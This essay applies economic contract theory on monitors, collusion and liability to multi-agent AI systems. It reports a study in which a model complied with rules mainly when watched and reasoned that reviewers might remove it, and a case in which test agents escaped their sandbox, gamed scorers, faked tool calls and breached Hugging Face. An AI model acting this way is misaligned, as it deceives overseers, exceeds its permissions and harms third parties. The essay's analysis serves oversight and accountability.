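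### Finding someone who is innocent

When fines must stay within a team, any fine one member pays goes to another member. The recipient gains from the failure, so they may have a reason to cause one. The fine avoids creating this incentive only if it goes to someone who couldn't have been responsible for the failure.

Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, turn this into a condition on evidence. For every profitable way to misbehave, the group must have some way of acting under which the evidence statistically clears an individual, even if it doesn't identify the culprit. A mediator can help by having the group vary its behaviour, since each variation may clear a different person.

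For example, a refund desk could have two workers and one supervisor, with a mediator picking one worker each day to sit idle. If the shop pays a wrong refund on a day when the second worker was idle, that worker is innocent and can collect fines from the first worker and the supervisor, even if nobody knows which of those two was careless. On days when the first worker is idle, the first worker is the innocent one.

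This requirement is weaker than that of the failure-attribution benchmarks, where a judge must name the component at fault. It is enough to provide incentives but not to guide repairs, because an owner who knows only that the second worker was not at fault still doesn't know which of the other two to fix.

### Who monitors the monitor

Another response to shirking is to hire a monitor. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked in 1972 how to pay one. According to *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), they proposed making the monitor the principal, who keeps what is left after paying everyone else. Rahman objects that this monitor would never confirm that a worker had worked, because paying the worker would reduce what the monitor keeps. The objection assumes that the two won't meet again, so the worker can't retaliate.

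In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob reports one without counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he reports none, again without counting. If she pays him the same either way, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

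In the general version, the principal secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then. Suppose the principal tells the worker to work with probability μ, and checking costs the monitor $1. The monitor receives 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking. With μ = 0.9, these payments are about $1.11 and $10.

| What the monitor does | Expected payment | Cost of checking | Net |
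|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Reports work without checking | 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Reports shirking without checking | 0.1 × $10 = $1 | $0 | $1 |

These payments make the monitor just willing to check, and if the principal pays slightly more, checking becomes the monitor's best choice. The principal needs the planned shirking because if the worker always worked, the monitor would know the right answer in advance and stop looking. The principal can make planned shirking rarer, but must then pay more for each report of it. If the worker is told to shirk one time in a hundred, the payment rises to $100. Where a harmless signal can replace shirking, such as Rahman's suggestion of asking the worker to change the colour of his socks, the principal need not lose any output.

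Organisations already use similar schemes. Retailers hire mystery shoppers, and some police departments have left wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in. Seeded errors at the refund desk test the supervisor in the same way, except that an owner who uses them only to measure the supervisor doesn't need to attach a reward. In Rahman's scheme, the worker itself makes the planned error, so the error is at least in the worker's own style.

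The scheme needs some adjustment for a worker that also makes accidental errors. Suppose the owner has the refund worker submit a wrong amount on purpose 10% of the time, and it gets 5% of the rest wrong by accident. Of every 145 wrong refunds, 100 are planned and 45 are accidents. A supervisor rewarded only for matching the secret instruction would get nothing for about three in ten of the errors it correctly reports. It would still do best to report every error it finds, because the reward for catching a planned one is so much larger. But an owner who counted the unrewarded reports as mistakes would underrate the supervisor.

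Rahman shows that the owner can deal with the monitor's own shortcuts without hiring someone to watch the monitor, and then someone else to watch that person. If a shortcut changes the pattern of reports, the owner can detect it and withhold payment. If it leaves the pattern the same whatever the worker does, it reveals the worker's shirking just as well as proper monitoring would, and the owner can let the monitor take it. The monitor may then find a further shortcut, but this chain ends when everyone has a finite number of options.

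Rahman points out a more serious weakness, which is that if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction, both can stop making an effort and still collect their pay. Keeping quiet remains a stable outcome, but nothing in the contract prevents them from talking. *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) also relies on giving team members different information. At a refund desk where the supervisor reads the worker's whole transcript, the supervisor would see the instruction to make an error.

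### Paying the supervisor to keep quiet

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argues that coalitions within an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. The article version, published in 1986, became the starting point for most later work. In its basic case, a supervisor finds evidence against a worker and can hide it in exchange for a payment.

Suppose the worker and the supervisor at the refund desk are both people. The worker will lose $100 if the supervisor shows the owner a delivery record that contradicts a refund. The worker would pay up to $100 for silence, so the owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor $100 for the evidence. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) uses a similar reward, giving the supervisor the wage that the worker loses. If secret payments are risky and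 only $60 of every $100 reaches the supervisor, a reward of just over $60 is enough. The reward shouldn't exceed $100 by much, because at $150 the two could stage an error, have the supervisor report it, and split a profit of $50.

The reward works because the delivery record is hard information, meaning that the supervisor can withhold it but can't forge it. The supervisor and worker can therefore collude only by hiding the record, and the owner can pay the supervisor more to reveal it than the worker would pay to hide it. If the supervisor could invent the record, the same $100 would reward false accusations. Che and colleagues study a case in between, where the supervisor can falsify a report only with the help of the worker it concerns. A worker won't normally help forge evidence against itself, so invented accusations remain unlikely, but the two can still produce a false clean report.

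A worker may also pay the supervisor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. Otherwise the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and its pay for an empty one. At the refund desk, a supervisor that hides what it found will have opened the order record, but one that agreed not to look won't have, so it is hard to distinguish from a lazy one. Threats can have the same effect as bribes, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a worker who can credibly threaten to retaliate against a monitor who reports.

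### When reports can be invented

Many reports from AI supervisors, such as a sentence of approval with no evidence, are soft information, which means the supervisor can make them up. According to Che and colleagues, Tirole argued that a supervisor becomes less useful as its information becomes harder to verify, and useless when nobody can verify any of it.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the worker's production cost is either low or high, and only the worker knows which. The supervisor has a clue about the cost, and the worker knows what the clue is. The supervisor can offer the worker a secret deal to coordinate what they tell the principal.

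But the supervisor has to make the offer without knowing the worker's cost. An offer that every worker would accept overpays some of them, so the supervisor prefers deals that leave some opportunities for joint deception unused. This benefits the principal, and supervision keeps some value even though every report could be false.

Supervision is most valuable to the principal when the supervisor's clue reveals something about the worker's cost, but not everything. Supervision is worthless if the clue reveals nothing, and also if it reveals the cost exactly, because the supervisor can then offer the worker just enough to cover that cost and the two act as one.

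The result comes from a model of bargaining over money, so it can't be applied directly to a pair of language models. But it suggests a risk to weigh against the benefits of an observer that shares the worker's weights or reads all its reasoning. If such an observer had a reason to side with the worker, very little would prevent the two from reaching an agreement.

Collusion can even help the principal. In the setting of Che and colleagues, a supervisor assesses two workers but sometimes sees a random signal. If the supervisor is competent 80% of the time, the signal is wrong about 15% of the time, and 5% of the time it shows that both workers shirked when both had worked. If the contract gives both workers good reason to work, the principal should suspect a signal that both shirked. Paying both as if the signal had been good is better than punishing them on bad evidence, and Che and colleagues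 find that a contract that tolerates collusion to correct such a signal is best when supervision is moderately reliable. The advantage disappears with only one worker. The reasoning also depends on the incentives having worked, so an owner who can't be sure they did should still investigate a report that everyone failed.

### Longer chains of overseers

The owner might try to protect the desk by adding a second supervisor to oversee the first. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models a chain in which each overseer decides whether to spend resources on an investigation, and then whether to keep or fire the person below. The principal at the top sees the final outcome and who fired whom, but not how hard anyone worked or investigated. The only incentive available is keeping or firing someone, much as an owner can renew or replace a model but can't pay it a bonus.

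They find that with a single overseer, the principal has limited means of getting the worker to make an effort. A second overseer can help, because the first then has a boss who may check whether it rewarded good work and punished bad work. More overseers can help too, as long as the one at the top remains uncertain enough about the outcome to bother investigating. Under some conditions, a longer chain costs the principal less.

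More surprisingly, better information can make the chain worse. Suppose that the overseers learn whether the task succeeded before they decide whether to investigate. Each can then work out from the outcome alone which decision will save its own job, so none of them investigates. The worker behaves as it would with no overseers at all, and works hard only if

*W* ≥ *k*/ω,

where *W* is the value of keeping the job, *k* is the cost of effort and ω measures how much effort improves the chance of success. With *W* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, the worker makes an effort only on tasks where ω is at least 0.4. For less responsive tasks, the salaries of the overseers buy nothing.

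If the same is true at the refund desk, a second supervisor should review the first one's decisions before complaints come in, because a reviewer who knows a customer has complained can agree with the complaint without opening the order record.

Landa and Le Bihan leave out collusion, but Strulovici (2021) includes it in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. In his model, guardians care only about material rewards, and any two neighbours in the chain can agree to avoid punishments that would hurt them both. If the size of rewards and punishments is limited, no such chain can sustain monitoring. Whether a third or fourth supervisor adds protection therefore depends mainly on whether the system's design lets neighbours make deals.

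### The argument that AI teams fit this theory

Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should apply this theory to systems of AI agents. Their "principal" may be a human or a supervising model.

1. Each agent receives inputs for its own task that it doesn't automatically share, such as its instructions, tool results and reasoning.
2. Informing the supervisor fully would mean exposing every intermediate step of every agent and having the supervisor process all of it, which is costly.
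3. So the supervisor misses some relevant information about what the agents knew and did.
4. Agents can develop goals that conflict with the supervisor's.
5. An agent with such a goal, private information and an awareness of oversight has reason to withhold or distort what it knows.

They call this last behaviour scheming and sort it into the two economic categories. It is hidden action when an agent secretly works against its instructions now. It is hidden information about what kind of agent it is when the agent behaves well until it has won trust, planning to act differently later.

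The first three steps are hard to dispute for large systems. They are weaker for a single incident at a refund desk, where a person can read the full trace in minutes, though even that trace leaves out the models' internal computation. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They reply that nobody can yet reliably read intent from a model's internal states, and that there would be little reason to delegate if observing everything took no effort.

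Steps one to three don't imply deception. The supervisors in earlier sections also lacked information, and they failed through shared errors and misplaced trust. The argument for deception therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. The evidence that Rauba and colleagues cite for that step comes largely from simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and some blackmailed people or leaked secrets. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but a worker handling refunds doesn't normally face the threat of being replaced.

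### Whether models have goals and respond to rewards

When economists model a worker, they assume the worker's goals stay the same from day to day, but a language model's behaviour can change with a few words in its prompt. For example, models judged the same failure differently depending on whether they were cast as the agent or the auditor. If a model has no stable goal, the owner can't predict what it would hide or what reward would stop it.

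Rauba and colleagues answer a related objection, that even people don't optimise as consistently as economic theory assumes. They reply that the assumption suits AI agents better than people, since developers train and deploy AI agents to optimise objectives. But a training reward shapes a model's habits and doesn't necessarily make the finished model pursue the reward, just as a dog trained with biscuits may keep sitting on command when no biscuit is on offer. After training, the refund supervisor receives nothing that corresponds to Bob's wage. Telling it that it will earn $10 per catch changes its prompt, and any effect depends on how the model learned to respond to such sentences.

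Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) are more cautious in *Teaming Up with AI*. They say it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the response depends on training. They also see an advantage in developers being able to program or train an agent's goals, which no employer can do with staff. They add that the companies providing the agents have their own interests. Those companies do respond to money, so the theory may fit a contract with the supervisor's vendor better than the supervisor itself.

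The best defence of the economic approach is that it may work even if the model has no goals. If training rewards a supervisor for reports that match a secret instruction, it will favour checking over guessing when checking earns more reward. Rahman's contract then works as a training method, whatever goals the model has. But training will equally favour any other habit that earns the same reward, including behaving well only when observed.

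### A model that complies when watched

In October 2026, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues tested this possibility in *Training Natural Schemers*. They gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, the aim of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They never showed it an example of complying only when watched.

The model then worked on three kinds of task, each with a company rule that served some users badly. A sales agent had to recommend the paid plan even to users who needed only the free one. A coding assistant had to skip error-fixing for users who didn't pay. A question-answering assistant had to withhold help on certain topics or pass the question to a weaker model. The researchers measured the difference in compliance rates between tasks in which a file indicated monitoring and tasks in which it indicated none.

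Further training rewarded the model for good work and for following the rule. Every training task was monitored, so a model that always complied and one that complied only when watched would have earned the same reward.

| Task | Compliance before, watched | Compliance before, unwatched | Gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0.0% | 10 points | 95 points |
| Coding | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1 point | 61 points |
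| Withholding answers | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 points | 43 points |

The averages cover four training runs per task, and the gap varied widely between runs. One coding run ended with a gap of only 2 points, and the gaps in the runs on withholding answers ranged from 26 to 71 points. A gap also appeared when the researchers tested each trained model on the two tasks it hadn't trained on.

A gap alone isn't enough to establish a motive. Before the further training, a control version without the implanted aims had a 35-point gap on the sales task, compared with 10 for the main model. The control's written reasoning mostly suggested that it was just following the policy, perhaps because the notice of a review drew attention to the rule. After the training, a classifier attributed 92–100% of the main model's watched compliance to reasoning about the consequences of oversight, up from 2–26%. The model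 typically reasoned that a reviewer might take it out of service, which would prevent it from helping future users. The researchers haven't yet validated the classifier against human labels.

The control largely rules out the reward alone as the cause of the effect. After the same training, the control model's behavior did not depend on oversight in two of the tasks, and it depended on oversight only somewhat in the third, because the model was following the policy. But the control model had received much less preparation than the main model, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the implanted aims from that of the amount of training. The researchers also chose task wordings that brought out the reasoning they wanted to study. The result replicated fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. In some runs, the gap began to shrink with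 more training.

This is good evidence that a model can keep an aim across similar tasks and plan around oversight. The evidence that models respond to threats as people do is much weaker. In a separate test, an agent had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Before the further training, the main model misrepresented the recommendation 13% of the time, while the original model and the control never did. Removing the parts of the prompt that threatened the model's survival or gave it influence left the rate at 11–17%, and the model usually cited the disruption to the executives it served as its reason. The further training mostly lowered the rate. Instructions apparently affected misrepresentation more than the stakes did. On the same benchmark, adding a prompt that urged the agent to pursue its goals raised the rate for another model, Gemini 3 Pro, from 3% to about 90%.

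Watched tests can't distinguish a worker that follows policy consistently from one that follows it mainly when watched. Suppose a worker at a refund desk follows the refund policy 97% of the time when watched and 2% when not, and the supervisor watches a tenth of its work. Overall compliance is 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.5%, but the audited records would show 97%. If losses appeared in the unwatched work, the desk's owner might well blame the payment tool or the customers before suspecting a worker with such a good record.

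The owner can look for this by giving the worker the same complaints twice and changing only the signs of monitoring, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did. A large gap in behavior would show that the worker's audited record does not predict its unwatched work, whatever the motive. A small gap is reassuring only if the worker treated the signs as real, because a worker that treats both versions as possible tests will behave well in both.

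## Records and legal rules that let outsiders assign responsibility

The owner of the refund desk can test a suspicion about the supervisor by resubmitting an old refund or planting a false one. A customer, a court or a regulator usually can't do either, so they depend on records that the shop or its vendors made, and both have a stake in who is held responsible.

Suppose the shop wrongly refuses a refund and tells a court that the supervisor was at fault. The court would need several things to believe this claim.

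| What the court needs | Doubt that remains without it |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs and outputs of both models | The worker may have left the customer's receipt out of what it sent to the supervisor. |
| The version and settings of each model | The shop may have tested a newer supervisor than the one that refused. |
| Logs that neither model can edit | The model at fault may have changed the log. |
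| Duties assigned before the event | The shop may have decided afterwards that checking receipts was the supervisor's job. |
| Access for an independent investigator | The shop may have shown the court only the runs that support its story. |

Settings matter because losses can occur even when a model works correctly. In an example from Solozobov, a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.72, and only payments that score at least 0.75 go to review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the model may have scored it badly, or the person who set the threshold may have set it too high. An investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for the threshold to determine which happened.

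Solozobov's record format also includes a hash chain, which makes edits visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later one too. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the latest one.

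### Whose agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages, reached the internet through it, and used exposed login credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems.

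The case involved hundreds of agents rather than a single worker and supervisor. Monitoring tools and on-call staff provided the supervision because OpenAI ran the tests without the reviewer model it offers in Codex. The same requirements still apply to the records.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but at the time of the disclosure it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI apparently didn't know either. In its incident report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

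Two days later, OpenAI staff followed an alert about unusual activity on the company's own systems to an outside storage account where agents had been leaving files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. Its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

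Neither company had made the link from its own records. The match is persuasive because the companies kept separate records and OpenAI had little to gain from a false confession. The match also depended on luck, since the activity that triggered OpenAI's alert had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the traces settled

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers had the agents' messages and about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' private reasoning.

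About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't measure each model's share of the responsibility. For example, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers.

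One agent made itself an orchestrator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. If the traces had contained only outputs, those nine agents might have seemed to act on their own initiative.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their records were complete. At first they had about 285 traces that OpenAI had selected, but after they reported gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider who receives only a company's selection can't make this check.

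At least 96 of the traces, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked. The agents had taken over a part of the system that carried out commands, so the trace showed one command while the system ran another. An uneditable log wouldn't have prevented this, because the result was already false when the log recorded it. An investigator also needs a separate record from the tool or server that received the real command.

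Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests among the faked calls, but they can't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI claims that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fake results in the traces OpenAI handed over, unless its graders and monitors use different logs.

Most of the traces were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

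### Agents, monitoring or containment

The records leave more doubt about which part of the system failed. The agents ignored instructions that limited them to one intended weakness per task. The containment had a route to the internet through the package server. Monitoring raised alarms, but people let the tests continue.

On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to discover that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July, more than a week after staff had found it.

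The attack would probably not have happened if the tests had been stopped on 27 June, if the server had had no route to the internet, or if the agents had kept to their instructions. Each of these three failures is therefore a but-for cause.

Whether the on-call staff were at fault depends on what their duties were. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and who may stop a run, which suggests that clear rules were missing in July. Without such rules, an outsider can establish that someone could have stopped the tests, but has trouble showing that a particular person had a duty to stop them.

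OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After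 Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

Another open question is whether better supervision would have worked. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the reviewer model in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Wijk and colleagues checked neither claim. Even if both are true, flagging an action isn't enough to stop it, as the alert of 27 June showed. The complaint alleges that in September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours.

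### How independent the investigators were

The joint investigation couldn't determine what OpenAI should have done, because the company and the investigators had agreed on seven questions that left out the safeguards, the planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiry METR wants, which would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the causes of that misbehaviour.

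The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they couldn't replay the internal research model's decisions because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators write that, except where they mark a removal, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

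The investigators also admit to a conflict of interest, because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't need companies to invite them.

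### Compensation when nobody can find the cause

A court may have to decide who pays even if the records never show which component failed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier for consumers. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software and AI systems as products. Liability is strict, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026) explains. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Four of its rules matter most here:

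- **Component makers (Article 8).** The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product. According to Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?*, so can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control.
- **Disclosure (Article 9).** If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence in its possession. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, notes that courts can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents.
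- **Presumptions (Article 10).** The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant may rebut any of these.
- **Joint liability (Article 12).** If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them.

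Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A shop that pays a wrong refund, or a company in Hugging Face's position, therefore has to rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

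Consumers also have to wait for their own country to pass the rules into law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December.

### A worker and a supervisor from different vendors

Suppose a company sells an app that tidies people's photo collections. A worker model from one vendor chooses photos to delete and is supposed to leave the customer's favourites alone. A supervisor model from another vendor is supposed to block the deletion if the worker chooses a favourite. The app deletes a customer's favourites, and restoring them costs €2,000.

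The log records the worker's request and the supervisor's approval, but not what either model received. Both models failed if they received the list of favourites, but neither did if the app's own code had dropped it.

The customer can sue the app company as the manufacturer without finding out which model was at fault. Since deleting her favourites is probably an obvious malfunction, the court would presume a defect. To collect from a vendor, she would have to prove that its model was defective and made the app defective. Joint liability applies only once the court has found at least two companies liable, so it doesn't make a vendor liable just because its model might have caused the deletion.

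After paying the €2,000, the app company can try to recover it from the vendors under national law or its contracts. This will be difficult because the company can't show that either model received the list.

Responsibility also depends on who changed the supervisor model. If its vendor caused the defect with an update, the vendor can't defend itself by arguing that the model worked when first sold. If the app company had retrained the supervisor, the company might count as its manufacturer.

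A court could also skip the search for the cause and hold liable the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) discuss this idea, mainly under US law, as a reason to hold AI providers liable rather than users. In the photo case, the cheapest precaution was probably to keep deleted photos for 30 days, which only the app company could have arranged.

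### Whether joint liability removes the reason to investigate

One objection to joint liability is that it gives companies little reason to find the true cause. Suppose the two vendors always split the €2,000 loss equally. A vendor that could prevent it for €1,500 wouldn't do so, because it would save only €1,000. It also wouldn't pay for an investigation that can't change its share. The partners who split their output equally had the same weak incentives.

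The two vendors don't have to split the loss equally. A vendor that pays can seek a contribution from the other, and it could use a good log to show that its own share should be less than half. This gives both vendors a reason to keep records.

But a log can also show that a vendor should pay more than an equal share. Suppose each vendor expects its log to show half the time that it owes nothing and half the time that it owes the full €2,000. It would pay €1,000 on average, the same as under an equal split without logs. If it could hide the bad logs and fall back on the equal split, it would pay only €500 on average, but outsiders would see only the logs that show it owes nothing.

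The reply is much stronger if missing logs count against the vendor that should have kept them. If a vendor without a log has to pay the full €2,000, keeping a log saves it €1,000 per loss on average. Accurate logs also restore the incentive to prevent losses, because a vendor that expects to pay the full €2,000 for its own mistake will spend €1,500 to avoid it.

Under the Directive, a product is presumed defective if the defendant withholds evidence from the customer, but Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has and doesn't require it to have kept a log. Claims between vendors depend on national law and contracts. If the vendors have agreed on a fixed split in advance, the objection applies in full. Matheson advises companies to include in their contracts with software developers access to the information needed to investigate a safety problem. The app company could also require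 each vendor to log every input and to bear the full loss if it can't produce its log.

### Logs that the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

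A refund desk or a photo app probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify what each log entry must contain, so a log could comply without separately recording what the worker and the supervisor received.

In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system of records in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It would register each AI system under an identified person or organisation and check the system's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it runs. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Registration would mainly help establish whose system did something. It might not have helped Hugging Face much, because the agents there used other people's credentials. The proposal is untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical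 validation among their open questions.

They also discuss oversight that learns from the responsible person, which makes it especially important to record which version of the model made each learned decision. Suppose the supervisor at the refund desk learns from the owner's rulings and gradually approves more late claims. When it wrongly approves one in March, the cause could be the vendor's original model or the owner's leniency in February. If the record shows the exact version and the rulings it learned from, an investigator can test the same claim on both that version and January's. If only the January version refuses the claim, the likely cause is something the supervisor learned in between, and the owner may share the blame.
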